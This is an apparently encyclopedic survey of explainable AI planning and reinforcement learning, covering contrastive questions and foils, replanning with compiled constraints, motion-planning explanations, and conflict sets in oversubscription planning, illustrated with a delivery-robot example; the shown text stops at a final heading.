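# Explaining automated planners and reinforcement learning agents: contrastive questions, policy summaries, counterfactuals and language models

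## Plans, policies and what it means to explain them

Explainable planning and explainable reinforcement learning are fields of artificial intelligence research that aim to help people understand sequences of automated decisions. Explainable planning deals with automated planners, which are programs that take a written description of a problem and search for a sequence of actions that solves it. Explainable reinforcement learning deals with agents that learn to act by trial and error from numerical rewards. Engineers have applied planners to drilling and electricity supply, and reinforcement learning to games and robots. People who depend on such a system often want to know why it took one course of action rather than another, how it tends to behave, or what would have led it to a different decision.

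Work on these questions began with expert systems, programs that applied rules supplied by specialists. From the 1970s on, users of the medical system MYCIN and its successors could type "How?" and "Why?". According to Gilbert, the answers were a by-product of the inference procedure, which kept a stack of unresolved goals and could print it. Planning systems had similar facilities, and *Explanation production by expert planners* criticised the usual output as canned text or a direct translation of internal data, unlike anything a person would write. Another early project, *Planning Text about Plans Interactively*, produced a program that discussed driving routes with its user. Interest then slowed until the late 2010s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on explainable AI. The programme dealt mainly with machine learning, and in response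 Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) proposed an agenda for planners in *Explainable Planning*. By 2018 ICAPS, the main planning conference, had a workshop called *EXplainable AI Planning*. The DARPA programme later widened to decision-making, and Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trace the growth of explainable reinforcement learning to it.

### A planning task

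A planning task is a formal description of an initial situation, the available actions and the goals. The situation is described by facts, which are statements such as "the robot is at the depot" that are either true or false. Each action has preconditions (facts that must be true before it can start), effects (facts that it makes true or false) and usually a cost. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial situation to the goals, and its cost is normally the sum of the costs of its actions. This approach comes from STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built in 1971. Researchers now commonly write tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

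Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel from a depot to a clinic. It can drive through a market, which takes 4 minutes, or along a ring road, which takes 6. Both actions require the robot to be at the depot and leave it at the clinic, so they differ only in duration. A planner that minimises time returns the plan through the market.

Plans for real tasks are harder to read. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of PDDL in which actions also have durations and several robots can act at once. Its warehouse example has only two robots, two pallets and six locations, but the plan has twelve timed actions. At one point a robot prepares a shelf and then drives away, which looks like wasted effort. It leaves because the other robot still has to bring a pallet there, and the preconditions allow a robot to enter a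 location only if it is unoccupied.

### A trained agent

Reinforcement learning starts from a Markov decision process, which Milani and colleagues write as M = (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. A policy π gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every state. The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s and following π from then on.

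An agent trained for the same delivery gets a reward of +20 for delivering the parcel, −1 for each minute and −30 for a collision. The probability of a collision is 0.1 in the market and 0 on the ring road, and a collision does not prevent the delivery. With γ = 1, the Q-values at the depot are as follows.

| | Market | Ring road |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +20 | +20 |
| Time | −4 | −6 |
| Expected loss from collisions | 0.1 × (−30) = −3 | 0 |
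| Q-value | 13 | 14 |

The agent picks the ring road, while the planner picks a different route. Neither has made a mistake; their choices differ because the planner's task accounts for travel time but not collisions.

The table shows more than the agent itself has. One common training method, Q-learning, adjusts each estimate after every step by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

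where r is the reward just received, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state s′, and α is a learning rate. If the estimate for the market stands at 13, α is 0.1 and the next drive ends in a collision, the reward for that drive is 20 − 4 − 30 = −14 and the estimate falls to 13 + 0.1 × (−14 − 13) = 10.3. Drives without a collision, each worth 16, pull it up again. The number settles near 13 if α shrinks over time, but nowhere does the procedure record a collision probability or keep the three kinds of reward apart. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the values, and then even the individual numbers have no entry that a person could look up.

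### What an explainer has to work with

A planner's task description is a model of the world that a person can read and query. Fox and colleagues stress that planning researchers follow Drew McDermott's maxim "axioms, not advice", so they specify in the model what actions do and leave the search to the planner. A user can therefore check each step of a plan against the model without knowing how the planner works, or change the model and run the planner again. A reinforcement learning agent starts without a model of the transition probabilities or the reward function, and many algorithms never build one. The user is then left with a policy, often a neural network, and Milani and colleagues note that people need additional steps to understand it. They can read off its Q-values, watch it in a simulator, or fit a simpler model to its choices.

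Planning researchers have argued that planners are well placed for explanation, but their own examples show the limits of this advantage. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The reversal was meant to keep supply within thermal limits at the evening peak, when the network would no longer be flexible enough to reconfigure. The model contained every step in this causal chain, but the action would still have puzzled an observer at the time. Describing the search procedure does not help either, because planners often choose actions by an estimated distance to the goal, and "because it got me closer to the goal" is true of nearly any action in any plan.

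Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, give two reasons why a readable model may not be enough. A user may be unable to reproduce the planner's reasoning, or may hold different beliefs about the task. Someone who thinks the market is closed on Tuesdays will reject the 4-minute plan even after being shown that it is faster than the 6-minute one.

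### Contrastive questions and foils

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people rarely want the complete causes of an event. They want to know why it happened rather than something else they expected. These contrastive questions have the form "why A rather than B?", and Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling A the fact and B the foil.

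People often leave the foil unstated, though the right answer depends on it. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but useless if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since heat would explain either act. Knowing the foil also makes the explanation shorter. A program explaining why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider" need only mention the six legs, whereas a full account would also cover eyes, wings and stinger. Similarly, a planner asked why it chose the market rather than the ring road can answer "It's faster" without mentioning the depot, the parcel or the clinic, because both routes share them. Miller complains that much of the software built for contrastive questions misses this opportunity by explaining the fact and the foil separately, which leaves the user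 to find the difference.

Two more of his findings are relevant to machines. People explain an event by selecting one or two of its many causes, and they treat explanation as a conversation, fitted to what the listener already believes. He also reports that people find statistics unsatisfying unless they come with a cause. For example, many people told that the market has a collision probability of 0.1 would then ask what the robot is likely to hit.

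Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants plans from three settings and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were why-questions, and 151 of the 168 (89.9%) fitted one of seven contrastive patterns, such as "why is action A used in this state, rather than action B?". This supports Miller, but in 75 of the 151 the foil was only the absence of the action, as in "why is A in the plan, rather than not in it?". Lipton had argued that contrasting a thing with its mere absence amounts to asking for all its causes, so in about half the cases the foil narrows the answer much less than in the beetle example. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, also dispute that every why-question has a foil. They hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and that unexpected events prompt contrasts.

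For planning, Chakraborti and colleagues turn the idea into a test. A user who is given plan π asks "why not π′?", where the foil π′ may be a whole plan or part of one. If the user asks "why not the ring road?", every plan that uses the ring road is a foil. An explanation succeeds when it lets the user verify that π′ does not solve the task as required, or that it does but is no better than π.

### One decision, a whole policy, a changed situation

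Surveys call explanations of a single decision local and explanations of a whole policy or model global. "Why did the robot take the ring road this morning?" calls for a local explanation, while "When does it avoid the market?" calls for a global one. The need for each can shift over a system's life. Krarup and colleagues report that when engineers automated drilling with a planner, users at first asked mostly global questions to check that the model was right, then moved to local questions about particular actions once they trusted it.

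Beyond this distinction the surveys diverge. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Puiutta and Veith also classify methods by when the explanation is produced. An intrinsic method builds a readable policy, such as a small decision tree, while a post-hoc method explains an opaque policy after training. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also separates methods that work for any policy from methods tied to one type of model. Milani and colleagues sort explanations by whether they refer to the features of the current state, to the training process and the parts of the decision process, or to long-term behaviour. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, covers more than 250 papers, finds no agreed scheme and proposes a new one based on what a method explains (a policy, a sequence of steps or an action) and how. The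 categories in these schemes do not correspond exactly. Milani and colleagues place a decision-tree policy under state features, because the tree shows which features led to an action, whereas Saulières places it under whole policies, because the tree is the policy. In planning, Chakraborti and colleagues divide explanations into those about the search algorithm, which mostly serve its developers, those about the task description, which serve users, and those that present the plan itself in an easily understood form.

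A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision or outcome to change, as in "If the market took 7 minutes, the planner would choose the ring road." It is easy to confuse with the answer to a contrastive question, since both mention something that did not happen. Miller uses "foil" for an imagined alternative outcome, such as taking the ring road, and "counterfactual" for an imagined alternative cause, such as a slower market. Not every paper follows this usage. *TREX* (2026), which covers agents with several objectives, says that counterfactual methods address why an agent chose one action over another, which is a contrastive question in Miller's terms. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports a later distinction by Miller, in which "why P rather than Q?" is called counterfactual and "why P but Q?", which asks about two things that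 both happened, is called bi-factual. "Why does the planner take the market but the trained agent the ring road?" is a bi-factual question.

### Truth, preference and performance

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the decision. If the planner's operator tells the clinic that the robot came through the market because that road is well lit, the explanation is unfaithful even if the road is well lit, because the planner counted only minutes. Miller would call it a justification, an account of why a decision is good that need not describe how it was made. He allows that an explainer who wants to win trust may sometimes prefer a convincing account to the most likely one. Milani and colleagues warn against this, because plausible explanations that aren't grounded in the agent's decision process may create unfounded trust.

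Fidelity is a narrower measure that is easier to compute: how often a simplified model of a policy chooses the same action as the policy. A short rule that agrees with the delivery agent in 95 of 100 states has a fidelity of 95% on those states. The rule can still be unfaithful to the agent's reasons. For instance, it might send the robot round the market because of noise, while the agent is avoiding crowds and the noisy hours happen to be the crowded ones.

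Subjective measures are participants' ratings of an explanation, such as how clear it was on a scale from 1 to 7. Objective measures record how well participants do on a task that the explanation should make easier, such as predicting which road the robot will take next. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that the field relies too heavily on ratings, which record opinions and may shift with the wording of a question. It proposes asking participants to predict an agent's next action, identify its goal from a list, find a change in the situation that would alter its action, or complete a task with it. The paper acknowledges that each test has weaknesses. For example, participants who guess between two roads would be right about half the time, and an explanation that names the next action makes predicting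 it trivial.

The word "objective" has a second meaning in this literature. In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *XRL-Bench* (2024), objective evaluation means evaluation without human judgement, and *XRL-Bench* includes fidelity among its measures. *XRL-Bench* leaves people out because they favour simple explanations, so relying on them heavily may reward persuasiveness. This is a fair objection to ratings. It is weaker against prediction tasks, where a persuasive falsehood should eventually lead to wrong answers, but much depends on which situations the test includes. Someone who is told that the trained agent avoided the market because it was closed may find the explanation clear, and will correctly predict that the agent takes the ring road as long as the test shows only the same crowded market. They will predict wrongly when the test includes an empty market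 with no risk of collision, which the agent has learned to recognise and drives straight through.

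## Answering "why this plan rather than that one?" by planning again

One way to answer "why the market rather than the ring road?" is to have the planner solve the task again with the user's foil, the ring road, as an extra requirement. The user then compares the result with the original plan. Krarup and colleagues developed this idea into a full method. They built on a 2012 proposal by David Smith, a member of the group, who described explanation as a repeated exchange in which the user keeps trying out alternatives.

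### From a question to a second plan

For the delivery robot, which needs 4 minutes through the market and 6 by the ring road, the method has six steps.

1. The user asks about an action: "Why does the robot drive through the market, rather than not?"
2. The program turns the question into a constraint, here that the plan must not include the drive through the market.
3. It compiles the constraint into the planning task, which means that it rewrites the task so that an ordinary planner cannot break the constraint.
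4. The planner solves the rewritten task and returns the ring road, which takes 6 minutes. This is the hypothetical plan.
5. A checking program called VAL tests the hypothetical plan against the original task. The ring road passes, because the original task allowed it too.
6. The user sees the two plans side by side, with their durations and with the differences in colour.

The user learns that avoiding the market would add 2 minutes. They may accept this or ask another question, which can either add a constraint to the rewritten task or start again from the original one. In the end they may be satisfied with the first plan, prefer one of the hypothetical plans, or reject them all. For example, someone who knows that the market is hosting a festival today might choose the 6-minute plan, even though the festival isn't in the task description.

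Krarup and colleagues write Π for the planning task and φ for the constraint. They define the restricted task Π × φ so that every plan that solves it also solves Π and satisfies φ. Asking two questions in a row gives the task (Π × φ₁) × φ₂. Constraints can only remove plans, so the best plan for Π × φ cannot have a lower cost than the best plan for Π. If a hypothetical plan has a lower cost than the original, the planner did not find the best plan the first time.

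Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, had already argued that such a program should be a wrapper around the user's existing planner. People use planners for costly and dangerous work such as oil-well drilling, and those who authorise a plan may have carefully verified the task description. An explanation based on a different planner or an altered description would be of little use to them. Checking each hypothetical plan against the original task guarantees that it is valid under the description they trust. The wrapper works with any planner that reads PDDL 2.1, the version of the language that covers durations and numbers, but the wrapper must be able to read and rewrite the task. The user and the planner must also use the same names for actions and objects. The user's beliefs about what the actions do may differ from the planner's model,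 and the method does not try to discover or correct those beliefs.

### The questions people ask

Krarup and colleagues ran the study of 168 questions described earlier to find out which constraints the method would need. They recruited people online who did not work in planning and paid them £10 each. Participants watched animations of three plans. In the first, a family crossed a river under restrictions on who could sail the boat; in the second, trucks and aeroplanes delivered six packages; and in the third, a robot arranged objects on a grid. Participants wrote down each question they had and the moment in the video that prompted it, and watched again until they had no more questions. The researchers then sorted the questions into seven patterns.

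| Pattern | Questions |
|---|---|
| Why is A in the plan, rather than not in it? | 75 |
| Why is A used in this state, rather than B? | 35 |
| Why is A not in the plan, rather than in it? | 17 |
| Why is A before (or after) B, rather than the other way round? | 10 |
| Why is A used outside a certain time window, rather than only inside it? | 6 |
| Why is A used at time T, rather than at least some time earlier or later? | 6 |
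| Why is A not used within a certain time window, rather than used within it? | 2 |

Of the other 17 questions, 11 began with "how" or "what", and 6 were why-questions about matters such as the animation software.

The researchers counted a question as contrastive even if the participant named no foil. One participant did name one, asking why the son had swapped places with the fisherman and adding that the fisherman should pick up the daughter. For a question like "Why did the truck go there?", the researchers supplied the opposite of what had happened as the foil. The table is therefore good evidence that seven patterns cover most of what these participants asked, but weaker evidence that they usually had a foil in mind. The mix of questions also depends on the setting. Krarup and colleagues cite a study of people assessing an agent in the computer game StarCraft, where over 70% of the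 questions were "what" questions, apparently because so much of the game's state is hidden. Their own participants had a full description of each task and could see everything in it.

### Writing a question into the task

PDDL has no statement for "do not use this action" or "do this before that". The compilations express these constraints by adding facts that record what the plan has done so far and using those facts in goals and preconditions.

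To forbid an action, the program adds a fact meaning the action has not happened. The fact is true at the start, the action makes it false, and the goals require it to be true at the end. No action can make it true again, so any plan that includes the forbidden action fails. The delivery task changes as follows, with the parcel on board throughout.

| | Original task | Market forbidden |
|---|---|---|
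| True at the start | Robot at depot | Robot at depot; market unused |
| Effects of driving through the market | Robot at clinic, not at depot | The same, and "market unused" becomes false |
| Effects of taking the ring road | Robot at clinic, not at depot | The same |
| Goals | Robot at clinic | Robot at clinic; market unused |
| Plan | Market, 4 minutes | Ring road, 6 minutes |

The same compilation explains why, in the warehouse plan, a robot called Tom prepares a shelf and then drives away, which looks like wasted effort. The original plan takes 20.0 minutes. If the user forbids that drive, the new plan takes 23.5 minutes, because the other robot, Jerry, can no longer get past Tom to deliver the second pallet, and Tom has to go back and fetch it.

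To force an action, the program adds a fact meaning that the action has happened. This fact is false at the start and becomes true when the action is completed, and the goals require it to be true. A user might wonder why Tom does not load the second pallet, since Tom drives up to it early in the plan. Forcing Tom to load it gives the same 23.5-minute plan as before. Tom still leaves without the pallet on its first visit, because the destination shelf is not ready and a robot cannot set up a shelf while carrying something. Tom prepares the shelf and then comes back.

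Changing the order of two actions takes more work. Suppose the user wants action a to come before action b. The program replaces both actions with new versions. The new a has an extra effect, a fact meaning that a is done, and the new b has that fact as an extra precondition, so b cannot start until a has finished. Another fact, true from the start, restricts the rule to these two actions, so that the planner does not waste time applying it to other robots and pallets. In the warehouse, Jerry unloads the first pallet before the second. When the user asks for the opposite order, the plan grows to 27.5 minutes and Tom rather than Jerry delivers the first pallet. The compilation rules out the wrong order but does not require the planner to use both actions, so a user who wants Jerry to make both deliveries has to force them with further questions.

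The time patterns give the action a precondition that is true only between two chosen moments. To answer "why A in this state, rather than B?", the program runs the original plan up to that state, applies B, and makes the resulting situation the start of a new task. It also schedules the effects of any actions still under way. The combined plan may be inefficient because it keeps the early part of the original plan, which the planner had chosen to prepare for something else.

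### When no plan satisfies the foil

Sometimes the changed task has no solution. In the warehouse, a user might ask why Tom sets up the shelf where the second pallet stands, rather than loading the pallet. If Tom loaded it at that point, both robots would be holding pallets and no shelf would be set up. A robot cannot set up a shelf while carrying a pallet, or put a pallet down on a shelf that is not set up, so both would be stuck.

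If no plan satisfies the foil, that fact is a good answer to the question, but the user has to work it out. The program displays only "there is no plan obtained and compilation of the question failed", and it displays the same message when the planner runs out of time on a task that has a solution. Proving that no solution exists is often difficult. A timeout gives the user nothing to verify, so it does not meet the test that Chakraborti and colleagues set for a contrastive explanation. Krarup and colleagues leave unsolvable foils to future work, and other researchers have looked for conflicts between goals that explain why no plan exists.

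### How long the answers take

A conversation with a planner is practical only if it answers quickly. Krarup and colleagues tested the speed of answers using the planner POPF on 12 benchmark tasks, four each about space-station crew schedules, stacking crates in depots, and lifts. For each task they generated ten random questions of each pattern, 840 in all, and gave the planner three minutes per question, or six for the hardest task. The median increase in the time to a first plan was below 4 seconds for every task, but the effect of individual questions varied much more. On the hardest task, which originally took 245 seconds, one question added 117 seconds, while another let the planner solve the task almost instantly.

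These medians leave out the 86 questions for which the planner found no plan in time. Questions that forbid an action failed most often, 30 times out of 120. Every such question failed on the two smallest crew-scheduling tasks, perhaps because few actions in a plan of about a dozen can be left out. This is a practical weakness because the most common pattern in the study of human questions is answered by forbidding an action.

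In another test, the researchers gave the planner 30 tasks and added as many as 12 random questions to each, allowing five minutes for each new plan. The planner handled all 12 questions on 20 tasks. On three tasks it had failed by the fifth question, which is roughly where real users stop. Difficulty usually came from one awkward constraint rather than the number of constraints, and planning time rose significantly with each added question on only 4 of the 30 tasks. That count may be too low, because a series of at most 12 questions would reveal only a fairly consistent slowdown. The test also left out the pattern that replaces an action in a given state, because fixing the start of the plan makes the task smaller.

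### What the comparison can get wrong

A planner may satisfy the user's request without answering the question behind it. In an example from Cashmore and colleagues, the user asks why Tom drives away from a pallet rather than picking it up. The planner makes Tom pick it up, put it straight back, and carry on as before. The new plan takes three and a half minutes longer but doesn't show what would happen if Tom delivered the pallet. Cashmore and colleagues suggested continuing the search until it finds a plan in which the forced action serves a purpose, and suspected that no compilation could guarantee this from the start.

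Krarup and colleagues later built a compilation that partly solves this problem by requiring the forced action to contribute to a goal. Every fact that the forced action makes true gets a marked copy. Any later action that relies on a marked fact has its own effects marked too, and the plan is acceptable only if at least one goal ends up marked. They tested this on an example in which a user asks for Tom to set up shelf 4, which nobody needs. The ordinary compilation adds the set-up as a pointless detour. With marking, Tom brings the first pallet to shelf 4, unloads it there, loads it again and takes it to its real destination. The set-up now contributes to a goal, as required, but the stop is still useless. Krarup and colleagues also doubt whether users always want their suggestion to serve a goal, since some may only want to know whether the plan has room for one more action.

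A hypothetical plan can also differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the question. One of their examples delays Tom's work on a shelf by at least 8 minutes. The new plan takes 7.5 minutes longer, which they attribute to Tom blocking Jerry's way. But in this plan Jerry also sets up a shelf that no pallet reaches, and Tom starts work at minute 17 although the question allowed minute 16. This late start accounts for about a minute of the delay. The interface uses separate colours for new, rescheduled and removed actions, but they do not show which changes followed from the question.

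Plan repair, which changes an existing plan as little as possible, would reduce such stray differences. Krarup and colleagues accept it as an alternative but argue that a clearly different plan is often more instructive than a worse one that stays close to the original. They also rely on the user to ask further questions.

Some questions do not fit the compilations. Suppose the robot also has to buy flowers in the market, and the user asks why it takes the market rather than the ring road *for getting the parcel to the clinic*. Forbidding the market would rule out the flowers as well. The user wants a plan in which the ring road contributes to the parcel's arrival and the market does not, though the robot may still go to the market for other reasons. In general, "why A rather than B for achieving P?" requires a plan in which B is among the causes of P and A is not. The planner would have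 to track which action each result depends on. Krarup and colleagues call this substantially harder than forbidding A and forcing B, and regard their marked facts as a first step. They expect a full solution to need linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over the course of a plan.

The most serious problem arises when the planner does not find the best plan. In the tests, replanning for one random question shortened a depot plan from 256 time units to about 171, so the original was far from optimal. Krarup and colleagues count this as a benefit, because a user who distrusts a plan may discover a better one. But the planner can also miss a good plan for the foil. If it found only a roundabout way of using the ring road, it might return a plan of 9 minutes instead of 6. The comparison would accurately reflect the plans it found, but the user would wrongly conclude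 that avoiding the market must add 5 minutes.

They reply that nobody can demand optimal plans here, because once a task includes numeric quantities, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists, and people who explain their own decisions work under similar limits. They concede that a user may accept an explanation because it is misleading, and that a program with no model of the user's beliefs would not detect this.

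### Whether users found it helpful

Krarup and colleagues asked 20 volunteers, mostly students, engineers, software developers and researchers, to imagine working in the warehouse and to question its plan until they were satisfied. Ten used the full interface. The other ten used a version that showed each hypothetical plan next to the original but didn't colour the differences or highlight the costs. Participants with the full interface averaged 5.1 questions and 24.2 minutes on the task, compared with 3.7 questions and 21.1 minutes in the other group. Their median satisfaction with the explanations was 4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 in the other group.

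The reported p-value of about 0.0000001 overstates the evidence for this difference. It is consistent with a test that treats about 160 ratings as independent, although they came from 20 people who each gave several. More importantly, both groups saw hypothetical plans, so the study is evidence that people like having the differences pointed out, but it did not test whether planning again explains more than, for example, a description of the original plan. Its measures were also subjective, and participants did not have to predict what the planner would do in a new situation.

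Participants' comments suggest that showing two plans side by side doesn't fully answer the question. One wanted the program to go further by "showing the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided", and another asked for an explanation written as a sentence. Krarup and colleagues agree, and suggest that future versions should use the causal structure of both plans, for example to report that without action A the planner needed another way to achieve P, and that B was the best it could find.

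### What a foil reveals about the user

A foil may also show what the user would like to happen. *RADAR-X*, by Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, describes a program built on this assumption that helps a fire chief plan the response to a fire. The chief enters the foil as a partial plan, which is a set of actions with some order among them. In the paper's example, the chief wants to send small engines and then big ones, and to post on social media and then address the press. The task allows neither pair, because sending the small engines rules out the big ones, and posting on social media rules out addressing the press separately.

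The program can explain such a failure by telling the chief which effects they overlooked. To do this, it must know in advance what the chief believes about the task, which Krarup and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming. To suggest a revised plan, it can then find the one that keeps as much of the foil as possible, show the chief the conflicting actions and ask them to choose, or list the largest combinations of actions that work together. In the example, there would be four such combinations, each with one action from each pair.

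The two teams differ on how much a program can reasonably infer from a question. Valmeekam and colleagues treat the four actions as hidden preferences. Krarup and colleagues assume the program cannot know why someone asks, since the reason may be confusion or curiosity. Letting the chief choose between conflicting actions is safer, because a wrong guess about their wishes then does little damage.

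### Questions about the path of a robot's arm

Motion planners work at a finer level than the planners described so far. They compute a path for a robot's body, such as the angle of every joint at each moment, and the user's foil is a path too. Brandão, Canal and colleagues, in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, let the user enter an expected path B by setting a few positions along it. People can seldom draw a path that avoids every obstacle and respects every limit, so many foils will be impossible for reasons that do not interest the user. The program therefore looks for a nearby path C that is possible. Starting from B, it minimises

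cost(ξ) + α Σₜ ‖ξ(t) − B(t)‖²

over all permitted paths ξ, where the sum adds up the squared distance from B at each time step t and α sets how much closeness to B matters. It then asks whether the user meant C, and compares the cost of C with that of the original path A.

In one simulation, a robot reached for a handle from the side. The hypothetical user expected it to approach from the front, but that path hit an object behind the robot. The program found a similar path that avoided the object, and reported that the original path scored better on the planner's objective.

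If C scores better than A on the planner's objective, the program attributes the choice to the planner and reports that it would have needed a starting guess closer to C. Planners of this type improve an initial path step by step and can get stuck on a poor one. For another type of planner, which tries out random positions, Brandão and colleagues run the planner again with more time and stop when it finds a path close to B. In their example, the planner had 10 seconds to plan a reach towards a shelf, and the user asked why the robot did not pass to the left of the table. The planner found such a path when it had 30 seconds, so the program answered that the time limit had been too short.

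## Explaining why goals cannot all be achieved together

People often want more from a plan than the available time, fuel or money allows. Oversubscription planning deals with such cases. Its tasks have hard goals, which every plan must achieve; soft goals, which the user would like to achieve; and a budget, which limits the total resources a plan can use. A user whose plan leaves out a soft goal will want to know why, and what they would have to give up to include it.

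One way to explain why a plan leaves out a goal is to require that goal and plan again, which yields a single new plan. In *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) instead propose reporting what all the plans that achieve the goal have in common, especially which other goals they cannot also achieve.

In one example, a truck has three packages to deliver and 13 units of fuel, which is enough to deliver any two of them but not all three. If the user asks why the truck does not deliver the first package, the answer is that it would then have to leave out the second or the third. This answer holds for every possible route, whereas a single alternative plan would show only one of these two outcomes.

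### Conflicts and corrections

Eifler and colleagues call a statement such as "the first package arrives" a plan property, because it is true or false of each plan. Property p entails property q if every plan with p also has q. A set of goals A excludes a set B if every plan that achieves all of A misses at least one goal in B, which they write as

⋀A ⇒ ¬⋀B.

Achieving goal A excludes achieving goal B exactly when no plan achieves both. To find every exclusion, a program therefore only has to find the sets of goals that no plan can achieve together. It can ignore any set that contains a smaller unachievable set, since adding goals never makes an unachievable set achievable.

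*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) adds a second kind of set, which describes how to resolve the conflicts. Let G be the set of all goals under discussion, and let τ(X) be the planning task in which a plan must achieve every goal in X.

- A minimal unsolvable subset (MUS) is a set C ⊆ G such that τ(C) is unsolvable, but τ(C′) is solvable for every C′ ⊊ C.
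- A minimal correction set (MCS) is a set R ⊆ G such that τ(G ∖ R) is solvable, but τ(G ∖ R′) is unsolvable for every R′ ⊊ R.

In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Cooking and the match both take up the evening, so the parent cannot do both, but shopping fits with either. The only MUS is {cooking, match}. The two correction sets are {cooking} and {match}, because a plan can achieve the remaining goals if either one is dropped.

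The MUSs determine the correction sets. A plan that achieves a set of goals also achieves every subset of it, so a set of goals is solvable exactly when it contains no MUS. The goals left after removing R from G are therefore solvable exactly when R includes at least one goal from every MUS. Such an R is called a hitting set of the MUSs, and the correction sets are the minimal hitting sets.

Suppose the parent also wants a haircut, and has time for any two of shopping, cooking and the haircut but not for all three. There are now two conflicts, {cooking, match} and {shopping, cooking, haircut}. The correction sets are {cooking}, {match, shopping} and {match, haircut}. Dropping only the match is no longer enough, because the parent does not have time for the other three goals.

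### From conflicts to answers

Say the current plan includes shopping, the match and the haircut, but not cooking. The parent can ask about cooking in four ways.

| Question | Sets | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why don't we cook? | {match}, {shopping, haircut} | Cooking conflicts with the match, and with shopping and the haircut together. |
| What if we cook? | {match}, {shopping, haircut} | You would lose the match, and either shopping or the haircut. |
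| Can we cook? | {match}, {shopping, haircut} | Not while keeping everything in the current plan. |
| How could we cook? | {match, shopping}, {match, haircut} | Give up the match and either shopping or the haircut. |

For the first three questions, the program takes each MUS that consists of cooking and goals the plan already achieves, and removes cooking from it. If Q is the set of goals in the question and T the set of goals the plan achieves, the answer is

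min {C ∖ Q | C is a MUS and C ⊆ T ∪ Q},

where "min" discards any set that contains another. If there is no such MUS, the parent can add cooking without losing anything. For the "how" question, the program uses the correction sets that leave cooking in place, and removes the goals F that the plan already misses:

min {R ∖ F | R is an MCS and R ∩ Q = ∅}.

If the parent insists on goals that cannot all be achieved together, there is no plan to ask about. The program then answers "Why is there no plan?" with the MUSs of those goals, and "How can I fix it?" with their correction sets. Fouilhé and colleagues collected the question types in interviews at a manufacturing company. They treat "Can we cook?" as a yes-or-no question about the current goals because the company's human planners never considered giving up a goal when answering this type of question.

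Putting the sets into words can easily introduce mistakes. For example, Eifler and colleagues describe a lift task in which one of four passengers conflicts with each of the other three, but their sample answer names the wrong passenger.

### Goals about the course of a plan

Users also care about how a plan unfolds, for example whether one package arrives before another. In *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues express such wishes in linear temporal logic, where □ means "always" and U means "until". "Never take the children shopping" becomes □¬at(children, shop), and "load package 1 before package 2" becomes ¬in(package 2, truck) U in(package 1, truck).

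The program turns each formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks whether the plan so far meets the condition, and adds the automaton to the planning task. A new fact is true at the end of the plan only if the plan has met the condition. The wish can then appear in conflicts like any other goal. In one example, a user asks why the plan does not deliver package 1 before package 2. The answer is that a truck would have to load package 1 more than once or use a particular road, both of which the user wanted to avoid.

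Desired properties that are temporal make the analysis harder. With four of them, one method finished only two tasks in each of three test domains, though it finished ten in the fourth. Someone also has to list the desired properties in advance, because the program reports conflicts only among those listed.

### Finding the conflicts

The simplest method starts with all the goals and removes them one at a time. In the original afternoon example, the planner finds no plan for all three goals, so it tries the three pairs. It finds plans for shopping with cooking and for shopping with the match, but none for cooking with the match. Each of these last two goals can be achieved alone, because each belongs to another pair that has a plan. Four calls to the planner are therefore enough to identify {cooking, match} as the only MUS. The search can also start with no goals and add them, which is quicker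 when only a few goals can be achieved together.

A set of n goals has 2ⁿ subsets, or 524,288 for 19 goals, and both versions may have to examine a large share of them. They also need the planner to prove that no plan achieves all the goals in a conflicting subset, so a timeout does not count as a conflict.

Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues developed two methods that avoid most of the repeated work. The first explores the possible situations once, stores those within the budget in a compact form, and looks up each set of goals there. The second runs a single search that records the largest sets of goals reached so far and abandons any situation that cannot improve on them. They tested both methods on 1,517 tasks adapted from planning competitions, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. When the budget was 75% of the cost of the cheapest known plan for all the goals, the single search finished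 745 tasks, compared with 522 for the older methods.

Even a perfect algorithm may find too many MUSs to report. In a card-game task from the 2020 paper, the budget allows any two of four suits but never three, so each of the four possible groups of three suits is a MUS. In general, if any k of n goals can be achieved together but no k + 1 can, the number of MUSs is the number of ways to choose k + 1 goals from n. With 19 goals and k = 9, that is 92,378. Real tasks usually have fewer. With a budget of 25%, the average number of MUSs was below 10 in 25 of the 45 domains, though one task had 3,060. These averages leave out the tasks that the program could not finish, which may well have had more.

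### Choosing what to tell the user

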